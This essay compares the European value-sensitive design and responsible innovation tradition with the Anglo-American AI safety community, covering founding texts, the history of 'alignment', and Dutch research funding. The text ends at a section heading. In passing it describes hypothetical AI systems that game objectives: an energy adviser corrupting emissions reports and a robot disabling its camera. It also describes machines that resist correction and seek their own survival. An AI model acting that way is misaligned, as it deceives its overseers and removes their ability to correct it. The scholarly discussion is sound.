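# The European value-sensitive design tradition and the Anglo-American AI safety community

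## The two research communities and the phrase they share

Two research communities study how to make artificial intelligence fit human values. One grew out of value-sensitive design, a method of designing technology that takes account of human values, and took root in Dutch universities and European research policy. The other is the AI safety community, a network of company labs, non-profit institutes, philanthropic funders, online forums and academics concerned with severe harm from advanced AI. Its main centres are in the United States and Britain. Members of both speak of "aligning" technology with human values, but they seem to have started using the phrase independently, and they apply it to different things.

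The labels "European" and "Anglo-American" are a rough guide to where each side's programmes and funders are, but a poor guide to researchers' nationalities. Value-sensitive design began in the United States with American public money, and its founding lab is still in Seattle. AI safety research has had European members throughout, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of its best-known early thinkers, who is Swedish and worked in Oxford. In the forum thread *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a contributor writing as davidad traced the spread of the term "AI alignment" and found it in use at OpenAI, at DeepMind and among scattered researchers in the Netherlands and Finland.

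### From Seattle to Delft

Value-sensitive design (VSD) covers the whole design process. Its practitioners consider direct stakeholders, who use the technology, and indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it. They also go back and forth between conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, as the Value Sensitive Design Lab explains in *About VSD*.

Batya Friedman, an American researcher in human-computer interaction, began value sensitive design. Friedman and Hendry (2019), in *Value Sensitive Design*, trace it to a 1992 paper on human agency and responsible computing that Friedman wrote with the psychologist Peter Kahn, and they date the name to 1996. CSLI Publications lists Friedman, the editor of the 1997 collection on the subject, as a professor at Colby College. In 1999 Friedman and Kahn joined the computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington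 in Seattle, where they set up the Value Sensitive Design Lab.

In early work on VSD, Friedman and Kahn recommended twelve values for designers to consider, including privacy, autonomy and ownership. Liao and Muller (2019), in *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, report that critics objected both that VSD lacked the grounds to declare such values binding and that the choice leaned toward Western, liberal ones.

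Researchers at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands developed value-sensitive design into design for values, which adds moral philosophy and engineering requirements. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) describes a process in which the designer collects the values of everyone affected and must then ask which of those values people have good reason to hold. For example, discrimination is not a value to design for, even if someone sincerely thinks it important to treat people of another race differently. The designer then translates the remaining values into norms, and the norms into requirements for the product.

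The name "Design for Values" has two senses. Van de Poel uses it as an umbrella for VSD, privacy-by-design and several related approaches, while the Delft Design for Values Institute, in *What is Design for Values?*, reserves it for an approach developed at TU Delft. The narrower sense is more useful for comparing communities. Delft gave Friedman an honorary doctorate in January 2020, and ideas have also travelled back to Seattle. According to the Value Sensitive Design Lab, the 2026 edition of Friedman and Hendry's book adds the values hierarchy, a tool Van de Poel proposed in 2013 for turning values into requirements.

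The philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven was the Delft institute's first scientific director, and the institute named Ibo van de Poel as his successor in 2022. Friedman and Hendry credit Van den Hoven with leading the work of bringing VSD to Europe and with developing responsible innovation, a European research-policy programme that asks researchers and the public to steer innovation toward socially acceptable ends while it is still under way. According to TU Delft's *Spreading the Responsible Innovation Approach*, Van den Hoven started a Dutch programme in 2005 and chaired the European Union's expert group on the subject in 2011. (The Fondazione Bassetti dates the Dutch funding from 2008.) To show what goes wrong without responsible innovation, the Delft researchers cite projects such as shale gas and the smart energy meter, which ran into trouble because nobody dealt with the ethical questions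 in time.

The hybrid intelligence community formed later, and most of its members are AI researchers. *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet and colleagues, 2020) defines hybrid intelligence as a combination of human and machine intelligence that extends what people can do instead of replacing them. Frank van Harmelen of VU Amsterdam leads the Dutch programme of that name, which runs from 2019 to 2029 and began with researchers from six universities. The University of Twente's *Hybrid Intelligence* lists four goals for these systems: collaboration, adaptivity, responsibility and the ability to explain norms and values.

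The clearest link between this programme and VSD is Catholijn Jonker, a computer scientist at Delft and Leiden who was among the applicants for the grant (Leiden University, 2019). Jonker had already organised two workshops on the future of VSD with Friedman, Van den Hoven and others, in Aarhus in 2015 and in Leiden in 2016. The Seattle and Delft groups have also published together, in the paper by Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, which Van den Hoven and Jonker co-authored.

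### From the Singularity Institute to the labs

The AI safety community started from a worry about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss for humanity's future. In *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden and colleagues (2023) describe the field's aim as preventing AI from posing such risks. They expect these risks to come more from future systems, with greater and more general abilities, than from present ones.

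Nearly all of the AI safety community's work before 2000 was speculation. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in the United States, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It first aimed to build a safe advanced AI and later worked on the dangers of one. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument that advanced AI could be dangerous to a wide public, at a time when deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was making AI systems far more capable. The field then gained funding and researchers, and more of its work became experimental.

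Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, took up the subject in the same years and later received a grant of over $5.5 million, the Future of Life Institute reported. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the turn to engineering to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that recast the philosophers' worries as five technical problems, including systems that exploit loopholes in their reward. OpenAI and DeepMind, two of the companies that build the most advanced systems, began their own alignment research.

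The AI safety community calls its central problem alignment. Burden and colleagues call an AI system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be one person, an institution or all of humanity. By that definition, a system could be perfectly aligned with a company and with nobody else. Alignment is also not quite the same as safety. Contributors to the thread where davidad wrote pointed out that an AI trying to do the right thing could still cause harm through carelessness, and that people might keep an unaligned AI safe by confining it.

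### The phrase in November 2014

Both communities adopted the language of alignment in the same month. Davidad traces the safety term to an essay that Russell published in November 2014, and Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) appeared on the 14th. According to a contributor to the forum thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*, MIRI researchers still wrote "Friendly AI" in drafts of 23 October but had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. In Europe, participants at a conference held in Rome from 19 to 21 November approved the European Commission's *Rome Declaration on Responsible Research and Innovation in Europe* (2014). *Science with and for Society* (Council of the European Union, 2014), a note dated 21 November, defined responsible research and innovation as the process of "aligning research and innovation to the values, needs and expectations of society".

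This looks like coincidence. AI does not come up in the Council's note, and the people who have tried to trace the safety term look elsewhere for its origin. One recalls that Russell suggested it to MIRI. Another asked Russell, who denied coining the name of the problem. Davidad also found "value alignment" in a little-cited 2002 conference paper. The MIRI dates come from drafts and are fairly reliable, but the rest is recollection and guesswork.

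The group in Rome wanted to align the research process (who sets the agenda, how researchers do the work, and who has access to the results), while Russell and MIRI wanted to align the goals of a machine. In an essay for Edge, Russell suggested that a household robot might learn what people want by watching its owner make coffee in the morning, and concluded that this sort of work "turns moral philosophy into a key industry sector". Van den Hoven had by then spent years running a centre for ethics and technology, from 2007 to 2013 according to Stanford HAI's *Jeroen van den Hoven*. Russell's essay, a short piece for general readers, mentions no such work.

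MIRI's researchers later dropped the word "value" deliberately, because they did not want readers to think that learning human values was the whole problem. The same contributor also thought "value alignment" could suggest that the machine has values of its own. Hybrid intelligence researchers use "align" in yet another way. Their announcement, published by Amsterdam Data Science as *Hybrid Intelligence Centre Launched*, describes people and artificial agents negotiating and aligning their goals and intentions, which implies that the people may adjust as well as the machine.

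### AI ethics is a third group

The AI ethics community studies the fairness, accountability and present harms of AI systems. Its members have argued publicly with safety researchers for years, and studies of "the divide" mostly measure that argument. VSD, by contrast, is a method for designing any kind of technology, and Liao and Muller place it within human-computer interaction, a field that long predates the current debate on AI. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* treats the debate on fairness in machine learning as separate from VSD but able to benefit from its insights.

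VSD and AI ethics do overlap. Friedman's 1997 collection opens with a chapter on bias in computer systems, written with Helen Nissenbaum, and Friedman has since worked with the computational linguist Emily Bender on "data statements", which document the language data that developers use. But the two fields are distinct enough that findings about AI ethics may not hold for VSD. Roytburg and Miller took their papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and the ethics and security of AI. None is a conference on design or human-computer interaction, so their count misses a good deal of VSD research. A gap between safety and ethics in their data is therefore only indirect evidence of a gap between safety and VSD, which could be wider or narrower.

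### An energy adviser for a city

Suppose a city buys an AI system to advise it on energy policy, including where to put wind turbines, whose homes to insulate first and what to charge for heating. A VSD researcher would first ask whom the advice affects. The officials who read it are direct stakeholders. Tenants, people living beside the turbines and the next generation of residents are indirect stakeholders, and they may care about cost, safety or fairness in ways that the officials do not. Correljé, Cuppen and colleagues argue in *Responsible Innovation in Energy Projects* that decision makers often ignore the values behind local resistance to energy projects, and that design could start from those values. A hybrid intelligence researcher would ask how the officials and the system share the work. A safety researcher would first ask what objective the system pursues and what happens as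 it gets better at pursuing it. If its developers trained it to reduce *reported* emissions, a capable enough system might do better by corrupting the reports than by cutting emissions. The safety researcher would ask whether the officials could notice this, and whether they could still correct the system or switch it off.

Answering one of these questions well does not answer the others. The city could hold a year of public meetings, agree on a list of values and still end up with a system that games its emissions figures. It could also have a system that does exactly what the energy department wants, even though the department has never spoken to a tenant.

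How far the two communities really differ, and whether either could use the other's work, is partly an empirical matter. Several kinds of evidence bear on it, and they test different things:

- Founding texts show how each side defined its problem at the start, though not what its researchers went on to do.
- With funding and institutional records one can check whether the two sides share money, posts and organisations. Shared money need not mean shared ideas.
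- Design cases test whether people can turn a value such as affordability into a requirement that an engineer can build to. Success with an energy meter may not carry over to a general-purpose AI model.
- Formal theory can give "aligned with a value" an exact meaning and prove what follows from it. Whether the assumptions hold in a real city is a separate question.
- Experiments can measure how consistently people identify values, and what training on people's preferences does to a model.
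- Systematic literature reviews count the topics and methods that recur in published work, within the limits of their search terms.
- Co-authorship and citation studies measure contact between groups. They miss influence that leaves no citation, and they often measure AI ethics where a reader might expect VSD.
- Recorded exchanges show what members of the two communities say when they answer each other directly, but the people who take part may not be typical of either side.

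## What the founding texts say the problem is

The founding texts of the two communities can be compared on five questions: what has to fit human values, whose values those are, what failure looks like, when it would happen, and who should act. Few of the authors answer all five explicitly, but their examples usually imply the remaining answers.

### The people designers overlook

Friedman's 1996 article in the magazine *Interactions* gave value-sensitive design its name. *User Autonomy* (Friedman and Nissenbaum 1996), a workshop paper from the same year, shows what the field's founders meant by failure. Friedman and Nissenbaum describe a colleague, "Jim", who was glad to get video-conferencing in his office but found after the first call that neither the camera nor the microphone had an off switch. He rigged up an index card to flip down over the lens and sewed a felt bag to muffle the microphone.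 The equipment apparently worked as its makers intended, but Friedman and Nissenbaum still considered it a failure because it took control away from the user. They define autonomy as the ability to act on one's own decisions, reasons and goals. The harm was small and already present, and a designer could have prevented it with a switch.

A decade later the founders, Friedman, Kahn and Borning, set out the full method in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*. They define a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life, and their examples range from friendship and clean air to morning tea. They deny that facts alone can settle what is valuable, and they leave each project to decide whether a moral value such as privacy should outrank a non-moral one such as taste. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) narrow the definition in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*.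 They keep the reference to what is important in people's lives but add "a focus on ethics and morality".

In the 2006 chapter, a design usually fails because the designer overlooked someone it affects. Designers of medical records systems, for instance, often planned for insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses but gave too little thought to patients' privacy. The chapter acknowledges that for some technologies everyone could count as an indirect stakeholder, so its rule of thumb is to give priority to people who are strongly affected and to large groups who are somewhat affected. The 2017 survey asks designers to justify both including and excluding a group, and to be open about their own values.

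The chapter also compares two meanings of trust. An American expert board had called a computer system trustworthy if it performs as expected, meaning correctly, securely, reliably and safely. For Friedman and colleagues, trust is a relationship between people, in which one person is vulnerable to another and believes that the other will not take advantage. Engineers could show that the city's energy adviser performs exactly as expected, and tenants could still have good reason not to trust the officials who use it. A good deal of AI safety research is about trust in the board's sense.

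### Van den Hoven and the European Commission

In his lecture *Values, Design and Information Technology*, subtitled "The front loading of ethics", van den Hoven calls VSD a way of doing ethics that assumes people can put values into the things they make. He argues that information technology matters so much because it partly makes up the institutions that use it, such as health care and public administration. The Seattle founders are a little more guarded about putting values into things. They hold that a design makes some values easier to realise and others harder, but that how people use it depends on their goals. A screwdriver, for example, is good for turning screws, passable as a poker and useless as a pillow.

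Van den Hoven's chapter *Value sensitive design and responsible innovation* (2013) connected the method to research policy. It defines an innovation as responsible if it expands the feasible options for solving a set of moral problems. On this view, a city that has to choose between its residents' privacy and an efficient electricity grid should look for a meter that provides both. The European Commission's expert group, which Van den Hoven chaired, broke the idea into steps. The group said innovators should find out the consequences of their work and the alternatives to it, judge both by moral values and society's needs, and then use the results as functional requirements for the design.

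The European Commission used the term "responsible research and innovation" (RRI) before it had defined it. At a workshop in 2011, few of the delegates had heard of RRI, and a Commission director asked them to help define it. People usually cite the Commission's leaflet *Responsible Research and Innovation* (2012) for the definition that followed. In it, the research commissioner, Máire Geoghegan-Quinn, called for research that responds to society's needs and ambitions and reflects its values. The University of Jaén's *What does Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI) mean?* gives the full definition, in which societal actors cooperate from start to finish to "better align both the process and its outcomes" with what European society values, needs and expects.

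Later versions of the definition make small but important changes. The version from the JRC, the Commission's in-house science service, leaves out the word "European", as does the Rome Declaration of November 2014. The Declaration also moves the cooperation between societal actors out of the definition and into a later paragraph. It adds the limit that decisions about research must take account of the principles on which the European Union rests, including human dignity, equality and the rights of minorities, so a majority's expectations do not settle everything. Van de Poel similarly limits the designer by ruling out discrimination as a value to design for.

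The definition is about aligning research. An AI model would count as one of the "outcomes" of research, so the definition could be stretched to cover a machine's behaviour, but nothing in it is about machines that pursue goals. The declaration's only mention of computing, on the European Commission's page about it, is that digital companies should pay particular attention to RRI because their products are everywhere.

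### A machine that does what it was told

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is about an AI that outperforms people at almost everything. Its argument rests on two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be benevolent. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that machines with very different final goals would have reason to pursue many of the same means, such as resources, their own survival and protection from anyone who might change their goals. If developers gave such a machine a goal that left something out, it would satisfy the letter of the goal in a way nobody wanted. A machine told to make people smile, for example, might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. It would also have reason to stop people from correcting it.

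Bostrom separates the "value-loading problem", how to get values into a machine, from the question of which values to choose. For the second, he takes seriously Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, in which the machine would do roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The proposal makes everyone a stakeholder but doesn't require consulting anyone. Bostrom leaves the work, which he calls "philosophy with a deadline", to researchers, mostly mathematicians and philosophers, who have to finish it before the machine exists.

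The deadline is probably the deepest difference from VSD. The motto of the 2017 survey is "progress, not perfection", so designers improve matters where they can. The 2006 chapter advises them to keep software flexible because new value conflicts tend to appear after people start using it. This is sensible if someone can always change the system later, but Bostrom's machine might prevent that, in which case a serious mistake could not be corrected. Any disagreement between the two groups is therefore partly about ethics and partly about whether future AI systems will in fact stay correctable.

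Russell makes a similar but briefer argument in an essay of November 2014. A machine's utility function (the formula that scores outcomes for it) "may not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race", and a capable machine will seek resources and its own survival. If the formula includes only some of what people care about, an optimiser will often push the rest to extreme values. For example, an AI adviser that scores a city's plans on emissions and cost but not warmth might leave the least profitable homes freezing. Russell also argues that value alignment is worth working on regardless of superintelligence, because household robots and self-driving cars will soon need a good part of the human value system.

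The Future of Life Institute's January 2015 open letter on research priorities is broader still. Its signatories asked for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not define "we" or "want". The accompanying research agenda, by Russell and two co-authors, covers unemployment, legal liability, autonomous weapons and privacy as well as the control of advanced AI. They call for economists, lawyers and philosophers alongside computer scientists. From this document alone, it would be hard to distinguish the safety community from responsible innovation.

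MIRI was more definite about the stakes. In a statement that the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), it warned that a system whose objectives don't fully capture "our real objectives" will probably end up with incentives that conflict with them catastrophically. In MIRI's circle, "value" became something of a placeholder for whatever the right goal turns out to be, which let researchers work on the technical problem while the argument about the goal continued. A VSD researcher could hardly work like that, since finding out what people value, and why, is a large part of the job.

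### From accidents to intentions

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), written mostly by researchers at Google and OpenAI, studies accidents, meaning cases where a designer had a task in mind but the system produced harmful and unexpected results. It sorts the causes by where the design went wrong, using a cleaning robot as its example. The objective may be wrong, so that the robot knocks over a vase because the objective covers only cleaning, or switches off its camera so that it finds no more mess. The objective may be right but impractical to check often, because a person can't inspect every room. Or the objective may be fine but the learning process dangerous, as when the robot experiments with a wet mop near an electrical socket or enters a building unlike any it trained in.

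"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that accidents in AI systems can be discussed without bringing in superintelligence. It leaves fairness, privacy and misuse to other papers, though it calls them important. It uses the designer's intentions as the standard throughout, and does not consider whether the people who live with its example cleaning robot wanted one.

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, defined the problem even more narrowly in *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018). An AI system A is aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition concerns motives and leaves out knowledge and skill. The city's energy adviser is aligned if it tries to do what the energy department wants, even if it misjudges how residents will react to higher prices. An adviser that understands the department perfectly but pursues a different goal is misaligned,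 even when its advice is good. Christiano explicitly treats working out which thing is right as a separate problem. The philosopher Iason Gabriel later drew a similar distinction between technical and normative questions, but argued that the two are interrelated.

A definition like this gives engineers a target, but, as Christiano acknowledges, a system can meet it while serving a thoroughly bad operator. He claims only that the narrower problem needs a name, because otherwise people confuse it with understanding human wishes or solving ethics.

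### Hybrid intelligence: a partner, with goals to negotiate

Akata and colleagues' 2020 research agenda for hybrid intelligence starts from almost the opposite worry to Bostrom's fear of a machine too capable for people to manage. They saw AI that had surpassed people at many kinds of pattern recognition but was poor at common sense, working with others and explaining itself. Language models have since made part of that diagnosis out of date, but although they can collaborate, they don't necessarily do it well.

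Their remedy is a division of labour in which people and artificial agents "negotiate and align goals, intentions and implications of actions", according to the programme's description on the Cultural AI website. The description also says these systems should take account of ethical, legal and societal values, but doesn't say how to choose among them. In VU Amsterdam's *How can we collaborate better with artificial intelligence?*, the programme's leader, Van Harmelen, gives the example of apps for people with diabetes. Most try only to change what the patient eats and how much they exercise. The Dutch researchers want a system that also involves the doctor, nurse and pharmacist without adding to their work, and that can explain their advice to the patient.

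This is recognisably a VSD concern, and some of the same people are involved. Aimee van Wynsberghe, one of Jonker's co-authors on the agenda, was, according to Friedman and Hendry, a visiting scholar at the Seattle lab and helped organise the 2015 workshop on the future of VSD.

| Text | What should fit human values | Whose values | Failure | When | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996 | Devices and interfaces | The user's | The user loses control of a device | Now | Designers |
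| Friedman and colleagues, 2006 | Computer systems in use | Direct and indirect stakeholders' | A working system harms people its designers forgot | Now, and as use changes | Designers, with stakeholders |
| European Commission, 2012 | Research and its results | European society's | Research that society doesn't need or won't accept | During the research | Researchers and the public together |
| Van den Hoven, 2013 | New products and institutions | Moral values and society's needs | A moral dilemma that better design could have removed | Early in design | Engineers and ethicists |
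| Bostrom, 2014 | A superintelligent machine's final goal | Humanity's, after idealisation | Permanent loss of control, perhaps extinction | At an unknown future date | Researchers, before the machine exists |
| Russell, 2014 | A machine's objective | The human race's | The machine pursues the wrong objective very well | Soon for robots, later for stronger AI | The AI field |
| Open letter, 2015 | AI systems | "Ours" | Anything from lost jobs to lost control | Near and long term | Many disciplines |
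| *Concrete Problems*, 2016 | A learning system's behaviour | The designer's intention | An accident | Now and soon | Machine learning researchers |
| Christiano, 2018 | An AI system's motives | The operator's | A powerful AI tries to do something else | As AI grows powerful | AI researchers |
| Akata and colleagues, 2020 | Joint goals of people and machines | The team's, within law and ethics | AI replaces people or can't work with them | Now | AI researchers, with other disciplines |

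The two communities differ more clearly in what can go wrong than in whose values are at stake. On the safety side, except in parts of the 2015 letter, the machine does something its makers did not intend, while on the VSD side it may do exactly what they intended, but to people they never considered. The column on whose values does not separate the communities, because the Commission and Bostrom both name a whole society or species, and Friedman and Nissenbaum in 1996 and Christiano in 2018 both name one person, the one who is supposed to be in charge. An engineer could read Christiano's definition as a demand for Jim's off switch in a machine that might resist being turned off.

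### How "align" entered each vocabulary

The European use of "alignment" predates November 2014. In *The EU Promotes Responsible Research and Innovation in Principle*, Novitzky and colleagues (2020) trace the beginnings of RRI to the EU's sixth research programme, which ran from 2002 to 2006, when the Commission took a growing interest in "better aligning science and society". The 2012 definition of RRI made "align" its central word, and the Rome Declaration later condensed that definition. The sociologist Stevienna de Saille (2015) reported agreement across the literature that responsible innovation "should be aligned to social needs". The Commission had therefore been speaking of alignment for at least two years when Russell's essay introduced a new use of the word in November 2014, the same month the Rome Declaration restated the European one.

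The vocabulary of alignment did not come from VSD. The word "align" does not appear in the 2006 chapter, and in the 2017 survey Friedman and colleagues use it only for people's values, which can "align or come into tension" within one person, between a person and a group, or between nations. The hybrid intelligence researchers' phrase about negotiating and aligning goals is closer to this usage than to Russell's.

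"Alignment" replaced earlier terms in the safety community. Bostrom wrote mainly of the "control problem". In the 2018 essay, Christiano recalls first following Bostrom in using that name for the narrower problem of getting AI to do what its operator wants. He kept "alignment" for the wider task of building AI that shares human values, which included clarifying what those values are. After some people objected to "control", he began calling the narrower problem "alignment" instead. Within four years, an influential use of the term had shifted from human values to an operator's wishes. Outsiders who expect "alignment" to include a theory of human values are using the older sense.

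The Commission used the word too early to have taken it from Russell. The safety authors show no sign of having read research policy, though a borrowing made in conversation would not appear in print.

### Is AI safety just the prevention of harm?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the field of AI safety should cover everyday harms as well as catastrophes, although people often contrast the two fields by assigning everyday harms to VSD and catastrophes to AI safety. Under what they call the Safety Conception, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Work on bias, invasion of privacy and lost livelihoods then qualifies just as much as work on AI takeover. They contrast this with the Catastrophic Conception, which restricts the field to disasters from future systems, and the Engineering Conception, which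 restricts it to the methods of safety engineering.

The two philosophers' evidence is that researchers define the word one way and use it another. Asked for a definition, many would give something like the Safety Conception, as *Concrete Problems* does. But the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, exists, by its own account, because misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced, and a 2024 study that the philosophers cite describes the field's members as interested in preventing catastrophic long-term events. Some of the philosophers' readings are debatable. For example, they take Richard Ngo's phrase "AGI safety" (safety for artificial general intelligence) as a name for the whole field, when Ngo may have meant only a part of it. They answer that their argument applies to any attempt to treat that part as a separate discipline.

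The explanatory half of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's case is strong. Research on interpreting models, or on training them with people's preferences, applies to present systems as much as to future ones, and a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is that both were in its training data. The practical half is weaker. They imagine one research community that funds projects by expected reduction in harm, one that looks only at catastrophes and one that insists on engineering. They conclude that the first would reduce harm most, but their description of it already assumes this. A real community with a broad remit has to guess which projects will reduce harm most, and it may neglect unlikely disasters that a specialised group would keep in view. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority.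 They suspect it would not come out ahead on merit, but offer no estimate.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini have researchers on fairness and accountability in mind, so applying their test to VSD is an extension. Under that test, Jim's camera would be a safety problem if an AI system ran it, and so would an energy adviser that overcharges tenants in one district, so severity no longer separates the communities. But even this broad definition leaves out part of VSD, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude work on power and legitimacy, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, on transparency as a good in itself, and on technology that helps people flourish. They add in a note that safety researchers assume a given outcome is harmful and measurable. Their definition therefore covers whether the city's adviser discriminates, but not who has the right to decide what heating should cost, which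 is the sort of question that comes first in VSD and responsible innovation.

### Texts that cross the line

Several works don't fit this division. The 1992 paper by Friedman and Kahn, from which VSD grew, is about whether a computer can be a moral agent. They argued that it can't, because it lacks intentions of its own, and that designers should not make it look like one. Readers of Bostrom and Christiano would recognise the subject, though not the answer. VSD also addresses long-term problems. The 2017 survey describes "multi-lifespan design" for problems that no single generation will see solved, such as recovery from genocide or the regrowth of old forests.

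Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2023 for assessing generative AI together with the people and institutions around it, and thought this could bring the ethics and safety communities together. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list Roel Dobbe, who works at Delft, among the other authors who link AI to safety engineering. Safety engineering, which has long dealt with aircraft and chemical plants, may offer easier common ground than moral philosophy because both communities already accept that organisations as well as machines cause accidents.

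### Definitions and practice

Founding texts are a poor guide to practice. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this about their own methods in the 2017 survey, noting that practice may match a method's written description more or less closely and that an expert will use a method differently from a novice. They also report that a search for "value sensitive design" in October 2017 found more than 3,500 works, but some of these works may use the phrase without their authors having spoken to any stakeholders.

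The same caution applies to *Concrete Problems*, since concern about extinction could have motivated the paper even though it leaves extinction out. It applies most strongly to the Commission, which had the clearest definition and a research programme, Horizon 2020, to carry it out. Novitzky and colleagues found that practice in that programme fell well short of the principle.

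## What funding and institutional records show

Taxpayers fund most of the Dutch and European programmes. Philanthropists and companies have paid for most AI safety research, though the British government has recently begun funding it too. The two groups share no main funders, and their funders attach very different conditions to the money.

### A research council that asks for ethicists and a paying partner

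The earliest Dutch programme was NWO-MVI, run by the Dutch Research Council (NWO). MVI is the Dutch abbreviation for "socially responsible innovation". Sources give its starting date as either 2005 or 2008, probably because Van den Hoven initiated it in 2005 and NWO began funding it in 2008. According to the Fondazione Bassetti, NWO planned in 2011 to spend a total of about €12 million on it. Researchers presented their projects that April at the programme's first conference in The Hague. The subjects the foundation lists include nanotechnology, health care, privacy, war and human enhancement, but not AI.

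In a call for proposals, NWO (2016) offered €125,000 for small projects and between €250,000 and €500,000 for large ones, to pay for postdocs, materials and cover for senior staff. Only multidisciplinary teams with at least one private partner paying part of the costs were eligible. An advisory board of academics and outsiders assessed the proposals, and NWO's humanities board made the final choice.

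The council later wrote responsible innovation into calls on other subjects. NWO's *Call for proposals Value from Biomass 2019*, worth €2.79 million, required every applicant to use the MVI approach. NWO's *HTSM MVI top-up* (2020) invited the leaders of 22 high-tech projects that had already won grants to apply for another €100,000 to €250,000 for research on ethical and social questions. They needed a team that combined the humanities, the social sciences and engineering, a plan for getting the results to stakeholders, and a wider committee of users to follow the work. This time they did not need a paying partner.

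NWO explained in the 2020 call that values such as safety and privacy can conflict, and that researchers should look for solutions that do justice to all of them. This condition for getting a grant is close to Van den Hoven's definition of responsible innovation. The council also wanted researchers to consider social questions from the start, which is hard to reconcile with offering a top-up to projects whose engineering plans had already won funding. The whole budget was €500,000, so at most five of the 22 projects could have received a top-up.

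To develop its energy adviser under the 2016 rules, the city from the earlier example would have needed engineers, an ethicist or a lawyer, and a company willing to pay. A tenants' association could have taken part, but it would have brought hardly any money. Nationaal Actieplan Integrale Innovatie's *Verkenning naar de verankering van sociaal-maatschappelijke aspecten in onderzoeks- en innovatieprogramma's* (2026), a review of Dutch research programmes that include MVI, found that compulsory co-funding sometimes shuts out civil society organisations. It can also lead to unequal treatment, particularly where people assume that whoever pays most should have most say.

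The reviewers interviewed 11 people, mostly programme managers, collected written answers from selected projects and discussed the results with about 90 people in four sessions. They found that many projects concentrate on developing the technology and bring in social scientists only at the end, often to study whether the public will accept the result. Such projects don't front-load ethics. The funders put forward the "best practices" that the reviewers examined, so ordinary projects may do worse. Because the review pooled more than a dozen programmes, its findings don't show how well MVI in particular has done.

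### Two grants for ten years

The largest Dutch awards came in 2019 from Gravitation, a scheme in which the education ministry pays for ten years of basic research and NWO selects the projects. NWO chose six of 34 applications. Zierse and Wassink report on TU Delft's news site that the ministry reserved €113.8 million. The six awards listed in Utrecht University's *Utrecht represented on all six Gravitation awards for groundbreaking research* total €113.5 million.

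Hybrid Intelligence received €19.0 million. The University of Groningen (2019) gives the same figure and describes the project in the same words as Utrecht, which suggests that both copied NWO's text. The €20 million that Amsterdam Data Science announced looks like the same grant rounded up. The grant averages a little over €300,000 a year for each of the six universities over ten years.

A second award, of €17.9 million, went to Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT), a philosophy programme on technologies such as AI, robots and synthetic biology. Its leader, Philip Brey of the University of Twente, argues in the university's *Gravitation grant for innovative outlook on the social and ethical challenges* that technology changes the basic concepts and values people use to judge it, so philosophers have to update those concepts first. On this view, a city's energy adviser might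 change what residents mean by a fair price, and a list of values written before the adviser was introduced could become outdated.

According to the Delft Design for Values Institute's *DDfV Researchers Co-Applicants in Two New NWO Gravitation Programmes* (2019), members of the institute joined both consortia, with the computer scientist Jonker in Hybrid Intelligence and the philosophers Van de Poel and Sabine Roeser in ESDiT. The people at Delft who knew most about building AI were therefore funded separately from those who knew most about values. ESDiT studies AI as one of several disruptive technologies, and Hybrid Intelligence includes ethical and legal values among the things its systems must take into account.

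PhD students do much of the work. Zierse and Wassink give an average of 36 new PhD students and 14.5 postdocs per consortium. The University of Groningen's *Almost halfway the NWO Gravitation programme Hybrid Intelligence* (2023) reports that by December 2023 the programme's first group of PhD students had nearly finished and it was recruiting the second. One of the programme's PhD students, Cor Steging, worked with Bart Verheij on a rule of Dutch law that defines when someone owes damages. They wrote the rule out formally, generated cases from it and trained a machine-learning model on them. The model mostly gave the right answers without having learned the rule, a problem that AI safety researchers would recognise.

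Since then, the programme's public reports have mostly covered its activities. It began with six universities and now has seven, according to *Time setter story* (2026) from TNO, a Dutch institute for applied research. Around the halfway point, VU Amsterdam reported work with surgeons in Rotterdam on a camera that can interpret medical language, and said the programme's research agenda had been cited hundreds of times. The programme's conference, HHAI, has moved from Amsterdam to Munich, Malmö and Pisa, and its organisers set the fifth edition for Brussels in July 2026. ESDiT and the ethics centre of the Dutch technical universities (4TU) scheduled their conference, listed on PhilEvents as *Technology Ethics in Turbulent Times*, for Wageningen that November. 4TU announced tracks including environmental philosophy, health, and technology and solidarity.

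Van Harmelen told VU Amsterdam that Google DeepMind had built an AI program that collaborates with scientists sooner than he expected. The Dutch team, which had a ten-year grant but not a company's computing resources, was still working on something similar.

### The Delft institute and a week in Leiden

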